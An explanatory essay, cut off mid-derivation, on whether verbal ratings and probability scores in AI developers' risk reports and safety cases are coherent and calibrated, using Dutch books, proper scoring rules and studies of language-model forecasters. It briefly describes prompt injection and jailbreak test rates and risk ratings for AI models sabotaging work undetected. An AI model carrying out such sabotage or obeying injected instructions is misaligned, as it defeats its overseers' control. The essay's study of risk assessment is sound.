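# Coherence and calibration of confidence scores in AI risk assessments and safety cases

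## Ratings and confidence labels in AI risk documents

Companies that build advanced AI models publish assessments of the models' dangers and state most of their conclusions in words. Anthropic rates a risk as "very low" or "very low but not negligible". OpenAI sorts its models into capability tiers named High and Critical. A confidence label is a word or grade like these that describes how likely or well supported a claim is, or how serious a risk is. Some assessors use numbers instead, such as a severity of 7 out of 10. An ad hoc score is a number that comes from a rule or someone's judgment rather than from probability theory.

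Executives and regulators use these labels when they decide whether to release a model, hold it back or demand more safeguards. Those decisions depend on the likelihood and severity of harm, so it matters what number, if any, a label represents. Probability theory provides two checks. A set of scores is coherent if some single probability distribution could produce all of them. It is calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims someone rates at 80% prove true.

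### The documents

Evaluation reports give a model's scores on sets of tasks and the results of red-team exercises, in which people or other AI models attack the model to make it misbehave. Developers usually publish both in a "system card" when they release a model. Many of the findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are rates. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), up from 96.23%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training to refuse, OpenAI gives refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals. The card also uses labels, such as "higher-severity" for some misaligned behaviour. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

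These percentages measure results on test prompts, not the probability that something goes wrong in the world. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases and warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. The confidence intervals cover sampling error on prompts of that kind, which is a much smaller uncertainty than whether a determined attacker gets through. If each injection independently had a 0.21% chance of success, a model would withstand a thousand in a row only about 12% of the time.

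A risk report gives an overall rating of the catastrophic risk from a developer's models, taking safeguards into account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models together, including those it runs only internally. It rates the risk from automated research and development as "very low". It rates the risks from sabotage by the models and from help with known chemical or biological weapons each as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from help with novel chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

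A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace, car and healthcare industries have since adopted it. The conclusion of a safety case is called the top claim. Narrower claims support it, down to the leaf claims, which rest directly on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template to work through an example for cyberattacks. Its top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it. The first is that the model would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, even without safeguards. The second is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. These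 are all yes-or-no statements, so the reader still has to judge how much confidence they deserve.

That example is an exercise rather than a case for a product on sale, but developers are adopting the format. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, lists safety cases among the company's new processes. Feakins and colleagues think the AI versions have lost much of what made the method work elsewhere. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests, whereas AI safety cases mostly rely, at the point of release, on testers having found nothing wrong. They also criticize one template for linking its claim about novel cyberattacks directly to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. If they are right, much of the confidence in such a case is confidence that the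 testers searched thoroughly.

### What a label can stand for

A rating of "very low" may mean that an event is improbable or that its expected harm (probability times severity) is small. These two measures can rank the same risks in opposite orders. For example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, while a 1-in-10 chance of one that kills 50 people has an expected toll of 5. The first risk ranks lower by probability but higher by expected harm.

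According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI keeps probability and severity separate by requiring providers to assess both for every systemic risk they identify. Anthropic also discusses likelihood and magnitude separately, but then issues a single rating. In a footnote on sabotage, the company reasons in terms of expected harm. Suppose a global catastrophe has probability *p* and harm *H*, and AI sabotage raises the probability from *p* to 1.5*p*. The added expected harm is 1.5*pH* − *pH* = 0.5*pH*, half the expected harm without sabotage. The "very low" in the sabotage rating could therefore describe either the chance that sabotage happens or the expected harm it adds, and a reader of the summary table cannot tell which.

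Labels can also grade the strength of the evidence. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) called the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". It was also "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, and "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment. "Moderately confident" describes the support for a claim on which the "very low" risk rating partly rests. Anthropic added that it understood the pathways to harm too poorly to reach a consensus on a precise probability.

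Anthropic's rating "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" combines a level of risk with a grade of evidence. The two are connected, because uncertainty about a small probability tends to push the estimate up. Someone who finds a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of disaster equally plausible should put the probability at about 5%, fifty times the lower figure. The rating doesn't make clear whether "low" already includes an adjustment of this kind.

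### Capability tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most dangerous AI capabilities, uses the labels High and Critical to mark what a model can do and to trigger safeguards. A model reaches High if its capabilities would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, where severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches Critical if its capabilities bring a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to such harm. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. OpenAI committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

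A model meets the Critical test for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The test does not include the likelihood that anyone will suffer an attack.

The history of Astra shows the difference. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it believed that Astra did meet it, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's evidence about the model grew while the tier's definition stayed the same.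 In the September post, OpenAI also judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for Astra to be fit for release. This is consistent with the label because "Critical" describes the model's capabilities, while the probability of severe harm also depends on the safeguards, who has access and what those people want. A weaker model that anyone can download, with no safeguards, might well be more likely to cause an attack.

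These definitions may not last. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because a document mostly written in 2023 no longer fits the systems it builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, OpenAI still applied the April 2025 conditions to Astra.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which Google DeepMind uses, defines "critical capability levels" as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes mitigation measures. OpenAI leaves that last condition implicit. Google first assesses inherent risk by comparing the model's capabilities with the level. If the model reaches the level, Google then assesses the residual risk that remains after mitigation, informed by a safety case. It can accept a model above a critical level if it finds the residual risk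 acceptable. For misuse, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and less protected. Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear at a lower threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

A model's tier does not establish how likely it is to have the capability. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it only thought the model might be Critical. That is sensible caution, but it means that a model can be treated as belonging to a tier when the odds that it does are modest. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, noted that Google likewise wrote in its summary for that model that it could not rule out various thresholds.

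### Order, difference and ratio

Tiers and verbal ratings are ordinal, meaning they only give an order. Critical ranks above High, but the scale doesn't specify by how much, and "twice as Critical" has no meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is 10 degrees warmer than 10 but not twice as hot. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are also meaningful. Deaths, dollars and probabilities are measured on ratio scales, so a 2% chance is twice a 1% chance.

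Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so an assessor cannot calculate it from ratings such as "very low" and "severe". Coding these words as 1 and 5 makes the multiplication possible, but the product has no meaning. Some ratings cannot even be ranked cleanly. "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" presumably ranks above "very low", but it also describes uncertainty, which a scale from low to high risk does not measure.

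### Confidence in a claim about probability

A claim that includes a probability, such as that harm above some level has at most a 1% chance, still needs a confidence level of its own. Barrett and colleagues describe how a developer can make a strong claim, that the system poses no cyber risk at all, but with a shakier argument for it. Or it can claim only that the probability of harm beyond a certain number of dollars or lives is no more than some percentage, which is easier to defend. This weaker claim can also be false, because the developer may have overlooked a way of using the model, or its tests may have missed something the model can do.

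Barrett and colleagues explain this with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny, and past records show that 1 in 20 of their sunny forecasts were wrong. If the record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can add that they are 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting process and is distinct from the forecast, even when the forecast is itself a probability.

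The comparison with weather forecasts holds up to a point. A forecast of sun tomorrow can be checked by tomorrow evening, but no single day or deployment can show whether the chance of a catastrophe was below 1%. AI developers also have no long record of catastrophe forecasts to count, so their equivalent of the 95% has to come from judging the argument.

It still changes the answer a great deal. Let *q* be the probability that the 1% claim is true, and *r* the chance of harm if it is false. The overall chance of harm is then at most

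0.01 × *q* + *r* × (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 95% and *r* at 20%, this comes to about 2%. With *q* at 80% it is 4.8%, and most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A decision-maker who hears only "at most 1%" could underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly five. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief in safety as an unspecified function of the claim's probability and the confidence in the argument. The sum above applies the law of total probability to harm.

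This sum works only if *q* is a degree of belief that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues start from that definition, which they take from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, but then say that a confidence of 0 means the argument gives the claim no adequate support. These are different quantities, because a claim with no support may well be true. Someone who set *q* to 0 for lack of evidence would be treating the claim as certainly false.

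Standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance work each level of risk requires, and a developer can justify a probability indirectly by showing that it followed them. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

### Coherent but not calibrated, and the reverse

Even numerical scores can pass one of the two checks, coherence or calibration, and fail the other. Suppose two assessors consider five models. For each model, they rate how confident they are that outsiders will break its safeguards within a month, and how confident they are that the safeguards will hold.

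| Model | Outcome | Assessor 1: broken / hold | Assessor 2: broken / hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broken | 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% |
| B | Broken | 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% |
| C | Held | 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% |
| D | Broken | 90% / 10% | 60% / 60% |
| E | Held | 90% / 10% | 40% / 40% |

Assessor 1's ratings are coherent, since the ratings for each pair of opposite claims add up to 100%. But only three of the five claims rated 90% came true, as did two of the five rated 10%. Three of the five claims that Assessor 2 rated 60% came true, as did two of the five rated 40%. Those ratings are perfectly calibrated, though in practice five claims at each rating are far too few to judge an assessor's calibration. However, Assessor 2's ratings for models D and E are incoherent. They add up to 120% for one model and 80% for the other, when they should add up to 100% because a model's safeguards either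 break or hold.

Assessor 1 is miscalibrated because the ratings did not match the outcomes when someone compared them. A score is uncalibrated if nobody has tied it to frequencies, either because no outcomes exist yet or because the score never stood for a probability. An uncalibrated score may still be a sound judgment. Anthropic's "moderately confident" is uncalibrated because the company gave neither a number nor a record of how often such claims prove true.

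## What makes a set of scores coherent

Claims can be opposites, like "broken" and "hold", but they can also be related in several other ways, and each relation limits the probabilities an assessor can coherently give them. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that an AI model causes serious harm through a cyberattack within a year at 5%, and the chance that it causes serious harm by any route within that year at 3%. Each number is plausible alone, but they can't both be right, because serious harm through a cyberattack is included in serious harm by any route.

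### Probability rules as constraints

Five rules cover most of the relations between claims in a risk assessment. In the table, P(X) is the probability of claim X.

| Rule | Constraint | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(not X) = 1 − P(X) | A 3% chance of harm by any route means a 97% chance of no harm |
| Inclusion | If X implies Y, then P(X) ≤ P(Y) | Harm by route A can have at most the 3% given to harm by any route |
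| Disjoint union | If X and Y cannot both be true, then P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) | Harm by other routes only would need a probability of 3% − 5% = −2% |
| Conjunction | P(X and Y) is at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y), and at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 | If route A needs both an attack (20%) and a failure of the safeguards (10%), it can have at most 10% |
| Conditioning | P(X and Y) = P(Y) × P(X given Y) | The chance that harm, if it occurs, comes by route A would be 5/3, or 167% |

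The conjunction rule gives only a range. An assessor who multiplies 20% by 10% to get 2% has assumed that attacks and failures are independent, which is not necessary for coherence. A score of 5% for route A is also coherent with those two figures, but it implies that the safeguards fail in a quarter of the cases where someone attacks. That may well be realistic, since attackers look for weak points.

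All of these constraints depend on what the claims mean. The two scores are compatible if the 5% covers five years and the 3% covers one, or if the 3% includes the effect of safeguards that the 5% leaves out. Before calling two scores contradictory, an auditor has to establish that they use the same period, severity threshold and set of safeguards.

### Bets that lose in every outcome

Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's classic argument for coherence treats a probability as a price. Suppose the assessor will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price equal to the claim's stated probability. A bettor sells the assessor a ticket on harm by route A for $0.05 and buys one on harm by any route for $0.03. The assessor has now paid a net $0.02.

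If no harm occurs, both tickets are worthless and the assessor loses $0.02. If harm comes by route A, both tickets pay $1, the payments cancel, and the assessor again loses $0.02. If harm comes only by another route, the assessor pays $1, collects nothing, and loses $1.02 in total. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

By de Finetti's theorem, a finite set of scores is coherent if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. If the scores come from a probability distribution, every bet priced at those scores has an expected value of zero under that distribution, so no combination of these bets can lose in every outcome. Conversely, if no distribution fits the scores, a flat surface separates them from all the coherent sets, and the tilt of that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

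*Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* (Nau, 1981) proved a version that covers conditional probabilities. The buyer of a conditional bet gets the price back if the condition fails. Suppose the assessor now gives 4% to harm by any route, 4% to route A, and 50% to route A given that harm occurs. By the conditioning rule, route A should have 2%. A bettor can sell the assessor one ticket on route A for $0.04, buy one conditional ticket for $0.50, and buy half a ticket on harm by any route for $0.02.

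- If no harm occurs, the bettor gets the $0.50 back and keeps $0.04 − $0.02 = $0.02.
- If harm comes only by another route, the bettor loses $0.50 on the conditional ticket, collects $0.50 on the half ticket, and is $0.02 ahead.
- If harm comes by route A, the bettor pays out $1 and collects $1.50. After the $0.52 spent and the $0.04 received, that again leaves $0.02.

Nau points out that on this approach the addition and multiplication rules are theorems that follow from the requirement that nobody can force a sure loss.

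An obvious objection is that AI developers don't sell bets on catastrophes, and some catastrophes might leave nobody to collect the winnings. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* recounts a related worry of de Finetti's, that people who expect to face an opponent may choose their prices with the opponent's opinions in mind. The prices would then no longer reveal what those people believe.

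Contradictory scores also cause trouble when no one is betting on them. Suppose a company's policy is to hold back any model with at least a 4% chance of causing serious harm. The assessor's 5% for route A would block the release, but the 3% for all routes together would allow it, so the decision would depend on which score someone happened to read.

### A lower penalty in every possible world

De Finetti's second argument uses a scoring rule instead of an opponent. A scoring rule is a formula that penalises a stated probability once the truth is known. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The table compares the assessor's confidence scores with an alternative pair that gives both claims 4%.

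| What happens | Total Brier score of 5% and 3% | Total Brier score of 4% and 4% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.0034 | 0.0032 | 0.0002 |
| Harm, but not by route A | 0.9434 | 0.9232 | 0.0202 |
| Harm by route A | 1.8434 | 1.8432 | 0.0002 |

The rival pair has a lower total penalty whatever happens, so it dominates the assessor's pair. The assessor could have worked this out without knowing anything about AI. The penalty on a single score can still rise. If no harm occurs, moving the overall figure from 3% to 4% raises its penalty from 0.0009 to 0.0016, but the penalty on route A falls by more than that.

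The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so stating one's real probability minimises the expected penalty. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give an example in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. Someone who believes a claim at 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.47 for saying 65%, so that rule is not proper.

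De Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of confidence scores, some coherent set gets a better Brier score in every possible world. Predd and colleagues extended this result to every continuous proper scoring rule. They also proved that, under any such rule, no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every world.

The proof works by projection. It treats each possible world as a point whose coordinates are the truth values of the claims. If the first coordinate is for harm by route A and the second is for harm by any route, "no harm" is (0, 0), "harm, but not by route A" is (0, 1) and "harm by route A" is (1, 1). No world is at (1, 0), because harm by route A is itself a harm. Each coherent pair of scores is an average of the three points, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds, so the coherent pairs fill the triangle between the points. The assessor's pair, (0.05,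 0.03), lies just outside the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The nearest point in the triangle is (0.04, 0.04).

The total Brier score is the squared distance from the scores to the corner that represents what happened. Because the triangle has no dents, the line from the outside point to the nearest coherent point meets the line from that coherent point to any corner at a right angle or a wider one. By Pythagoras, moving to the nearest coherent point reduces the squared distance to every corner by at least the squared length of the move. Here the move is 0.01 in each direction, so the reduction is at least 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, the amount in the top and bottom rows of the table.

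For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex curve and its tangent. Let *s*(1, *x*) be the penalty for a score of *x* when the claim is true and *s*(0, *x*) the penalty when it is false. The curve is

φ(*x*) = −*x* *s*(1, *x*) − (1 − *x*) *s*(0, *x*).

The penalty for *x* equals the gap, at the outcome, between this curve and its tangent at *x*, plus a term that does not depend on *x*. When a point moves to the nearest member of a convex set, these gaps satisfy the same inequality as squared distances, so the move again lowers the total penalty in every world.

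For the converse, suppose *f* is a coherent set and a rival *g* does at least as well at every corner. The difference between their gaps changes linearly between corners, so *g* also does at least as well at every weighted average of the corners, including *f* itself. The gap from *f* to itself is zero, so the gap from *f* to *g* must also be zero, which makes *g* the same set as *f*.

Schervish and colleagues show that under some discontinuous proper scoring rules, no coherent set of scores dominates an incoherent one, although under mild conditions on the rule, a forecast chosen at random from several may still dominate it.

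A coherent set of scores can still be a bad one. The theorem guarantees only that some coherent pair of scores beats the assessor's 5% and 3%, not that every one does. Giving 1% to route A and 90% to harm by any route is coherent, but if no harm occurs, the total penalty is about 0.81, well over 200 times the assessor's. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the extreme case of a coherent forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

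### Norton's charge of circularity

Some philosophers use the domination theorem to argue that anyone who cares about accuracy should have beliefs that obey the rules of probability. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, replies that this argument is circular because the choice of scoring rule already assumes the conclusion. The Brier score squares each error. Norton shows that with three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, changing the exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 breaks the proof, because the best confidence scores no longer add up to 100%. With 28 outcomes and an exponent of 4, the best equal scores are 25% each, or 700% in total.

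A penalty with an exponent of 4 still falls as a score gets closer to the truth, so rewarding closeness to the truth is not enough to favour probabilities. Proper rules do favour them, and statisticians designed those rules to reward people for stating probabilities. The philosopher James Joyce defended the use of proper rules by arguing that a reasonable rule shouldn't exclude any coherent set of scores in advance, since one-sixth for each face of a fair die is plainly acceptable. Norton answers that this demand looks harmless but, combined with Joyce's other conditions, rules out everything except probabilities.

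Norton's objection is convincing against the claim that accuracy alone can persuade someone who doesn't already accept probability. It matters less for an assessor who publishes "5%" as a chance of harm, because calling it a chance already accepts the rules of probability. If 28 outcomes were equally frequent, the assessor would score best under the rule with an exponent of 4 by giving 25% to each, and no reader would want a percentage to mean that. The theorem gives no reason to make scores add up as probabilities do when nobody offered them as probabilities, such as a severity of 7 out of 10.

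The example of 5% and 3% also holds under Norton's change of exponent. For any exponent above 1, replacing both scores with 4% lowers the total penalty in all three worlds. If no harm occurs or harm comes by route A, the two errors become equal while their sum stays the same, which lowers the penalty. If harm comes only by another route, both errors shrink.

### A test for longer lists

Two scores are easy to compare by eye, but checking a dozen requires a procedure because a contradiction may appear only when several scores are considered together.

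1. List the possible worlds. These are all the combinations of true and false for the claims, except those that logic or the definitions rule out.
2. Give each world an unknown weight of at least 0, with all the weights adding up to 1. For each claim, require the weights of the worlds where it is true to add up to its score.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to find out whether any weights meet all the requirements. If some do, the scores are coherent.
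4. If none do, find the nearest coherent set and measure the distance to it.

In the example, harm comes by route A in only one world, so that world must have a weight of 0.05. Harm by any route occurs in that world and in the world where harm comes only by another route, and their weights must add up to 0.03. The second world would need a weight of −0.02, so no distribution fits. Nau shows that the search for a distribution and the search for a sure-win bet are two forms of the same linear program. A solver that finds no distribution can therefore return the Dutch book, which the auditor can use to see which scores conflict.

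The method can also find the range of coherent scores for a claim that the assessor did not score. Suppose the assessor gives 2% to harm by route A and 3% to harm by route B. The score for harm by at least one route must then be between 3%, if harm by A always comes with harm by B, and 5%, if the two never occur together.

The number of worlds can double with every claim. Ten claims give at most 1,024 worlds, which a laptop can handle instantly, but forty can give more than a trillion. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* notes that checking whether a set of logical formulas can all be true, a classic hard problem, is a special case of checking coherence. Computing time is seldom the obstacle in risk assessments, because they contain few numbers. Deciding which worlds are possible is harder, because someone has to read the claims and work out which ones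 imply or exclude others.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a language model write negations, exhaustive alternatives and nested versions of forecasting questions, and used a model to reject faulty ones. They checked 150 of the approved groups of questions by hand and found no errors.

### How incoherent a set of scores is

A yes-or-no test of coherence treats 5% against 3% the same as 50% against 3%. Andrews and Sarkar measure how incoherent a set of scores is by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. In the example, the bettor makes $0.02 on two tickets, or $0.01 per ticket. They prove that this profit always equals the size of the smallest correction that makes the scores coherent, where a correction's size is the largest change it makes to any one score. In the example, both scores have to move by one percentage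 point.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines a family of measures. Each is built from a function that compares two probabilities. The function is zero only when they are equal, and it is strictly convex, so it curves upwards as they move apart. Adding up its values over all the claims gives the distance between the scores and a coherent set, and the incoherence of the scores is the smallest such distance. Hess and Levine prove that only one coherent set is closest, provided that at least one is a finite distance away, so the method also gives a unique way to repair the scores.

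With squared differences, the incoherence of 5% and 3% is 0.0002 and the repair is 4% for both. Hess and Levine use the theorem of Predd and colleagues to show that, if the measure comes from a proper scoring rule, the repair improves the total score by at least the incoherence, whatever happens. Another choice is the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the assessor gave to what happened. Under that rule, the repair takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.9% for both claims and improves the total score by at least about 0.0026.

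The choice between squared differences and the logarithmic measure matters most for small probabilities. Suppose one assessor gives 51% to route A and 49% to harm by any route, while another gives 0.1% and 0.01%. The second assessor's scores differ by a factor of ten, which could change a decision about a catastrophe. Measured by squared differences, the first assessor's contradiction is about 500 times as bad as the second's. On the logarithmic measure, the contradictions score 0.00040 and 0.00047, so the second is slightly worse. The logarithmic measure therefore seems the better guide for rare and severe harms.

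Measures of this kind can't be used to compare assessments that score different claims. Andrews and Sarkar note that their measure can only rise or stay the same as someone adds claims to a list. A single published probability is coherent by default, but breaking it down into a dozen related claims gives the assessor more chances to be inconsistent.

### Does coherence predict accuracy?

An auditor can check coherence today, but the outcomes needed to check accuracy may take years to arrive or never come, so it would be useful if coherence were a sign of accuracy. Language models that forecast events are convenient for testing whether it is, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions without earlier answers influencing later ones.

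In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They turned questions from forecasting websites and news articles into groups whose answers should obey one of ten rules, such as negation, inclusion or conditioning. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups. For each forecaster, they compared the average size of its violations with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved.

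Forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate. With a measure based on guaranteed betting profit, the correlation was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. With a measure based on sampling error, it was 0.85 and 0.66. The correlations also varied widely between rules. For the betting measure, violations of the conditioning rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score, while violations of the negation rule had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Negation is the easiest rule to check, but a forecaster who knows nothing can satisfy it by answering 50% to every question.

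Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that consistency and accuracy may be linked only because better models are better at both. Their questions also resolved within months. They hope the link holds over longer periods and have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. However, a link found on elections and sports may not extend to catastrophes.

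Newer experiments found a similar link. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, with 14 overlapping questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked ranged from 0.002 against the most coherent model to 0.199 against the least, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. A few models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could make them look more accurate than they are.

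These are comparisons between forecasters. For someone reading one assessment, it matters more whether a contradiction shows which scores are wrong. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested this on seven recent models with problems whose exact answers he could compute. One problem gave the track records of several news sources. Potash asked for the probability of a claim directly. In separate calls, he asked for the probability that a source was careful, and for the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was not. By the law of total probability, these separate answers should combine to give the direct answer.

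In the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and combined answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. In every model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because the gap between two answers to the same question can't exceed their combined error. A gap therefore means that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one to correct. The less accurate answer was usually the direct one in Gemini 3.8 Flash and the combined one in Claude Haiku 5.5.

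Calibration tests can miss such contradictions because they usually ask each question in only one form. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities. They asked it 480 pairs of questions, one on whether a label applied and one on whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times as much as random variation between repeated calls would explain. When exactly one of three labels had to apply, Jev's probabilities for them added up to 114% on average.

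Some tests have found little incoherence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on mutually exclusive outcomes and on chains of outcomes that imply one another. Incoherence also depends heavily on how the questions are asked. Andrews and Sarkar found that their main model's incoherence almost disappeared when they put all 14 questions in one prompt, and rose when they asked the questions separately and added an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Coherence is therefore weaker evidence about a published report, since authors who see all their scores in one table can remove the contradictions without learning anything new about the risks.

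### What happens when someone forces scores to agree

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions, found contradictions in its own answers and adjusted those answers. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used to make the adjustment, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. On 1,587 test questions, moving its answers to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Averaging ten separate runs, without enforcing coherence, improved it by 6.6%. Training a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions and revise the probabilities worked best, improving the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every contradiction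 but made the Brier score 4% worse.

That last result is consistent with the domination theorem, which concerns the nearest coherent set and the total penalty over all the related claims. Yuan and colleagues calculated the Brier score only on the original questions, not on the related ones they had generated.

They also show that moving to the nearest coherent set can make a good forecast worse. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the repair makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, worse, even though the total expected penalty falls. In a risk assessment, that forecast could be the overall figure on which a release decision depends. Arithmetic can show that 5% and 3% conflict, but someone has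 to check the evidence to find out which is mistaken.

### Weighting people by their coherence

People's probability judgments are incoherent too, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-4's departures from the rules as similar to human ones. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* explains that simply averaging many people's forecasts requires each person to be coherent and to answer every question. The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed instead to gather everyone's forecasts and find the coherent set with the smallest total squared difference from them.

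A further step is to give more weight to coherent assessors, as *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* does. Suppose a second assessor joins the one in the example and gives 4% to route A and 10% to harm by any route. The plain average for harm by any route is 6.5%. If the second assessor gets three times the first's weight for being coherent, the average becomes 8.25%. This method doesn't require a record of how either assessor's past forecasts turned out, which is an advantage where few or no such records exist.

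The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 American presidential election. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting people by two measures of their likely credibility made coherent pooling significantly more accurate.

Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found two ways coherence can help. Some tasks, such as combining new evidence with a prior probability, can't be done accurately without following the rules. In other tasks, coherence is a clue that a person knows the subject. They also found that weighting by coherence, especially in its more extreme forms, sometimes made the pooled judgment less accurate. A panel on AI risk could have this problem if its best-informed member were careless with arithmetic, because colleagues who knew less but whose numbers added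 up would get more weight.

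## When an ad hoc score is a probability on another scale

The coherence tests apply to numbers offered as probabilities. Many confidence scores aren't offered that way. An assessor may give 7 out of 10, or 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and see no reason to follow the rules of probability. In 1982 the British statistician Dennis Lindley argued that the rules apply anyway. He proved that, under certain assumptions, a set of ad hoc scores either converts into coherent probabilities by a fixed formula or does worse than some other set of scores whatever happens.

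### From a penalty to a probability

Suppose an assessor gives a claim the score *x*. The penalty is *f*(*x*, 1) if the claim is true and *f*(*x*, 0) if it is false, and penalties on different claims add up. Raising the score reduces the penalty on a true claim and increases the penalty on a false one. The score need not be a probability, or even lie between 0 and 1.

Now the assessor raises the score by a tiny amount *h*. Write *f*′ for the slope of the penalty as *x* changes. If the claim is false, the change costs *f*′(*x*, 0)*h*. If it is true, the change saves −*f*′(*x*, 1)*h*, which is a positive amount because the slope *f*′(*x*, 1) is negative. Raising the score is therefore a small bet on the claim. It has the same result as buying a ticket for *f*′(*x*, 0)*h* that pays (*f*′(*x*, 0) − *f*′(*x*, 1))*h* if the claim is true. The price of the ticket per dollar of payout is

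*p* = *f*′(*x*, 0) / (*f*′(*x*, 0) − *f*′(*x*, 1)).

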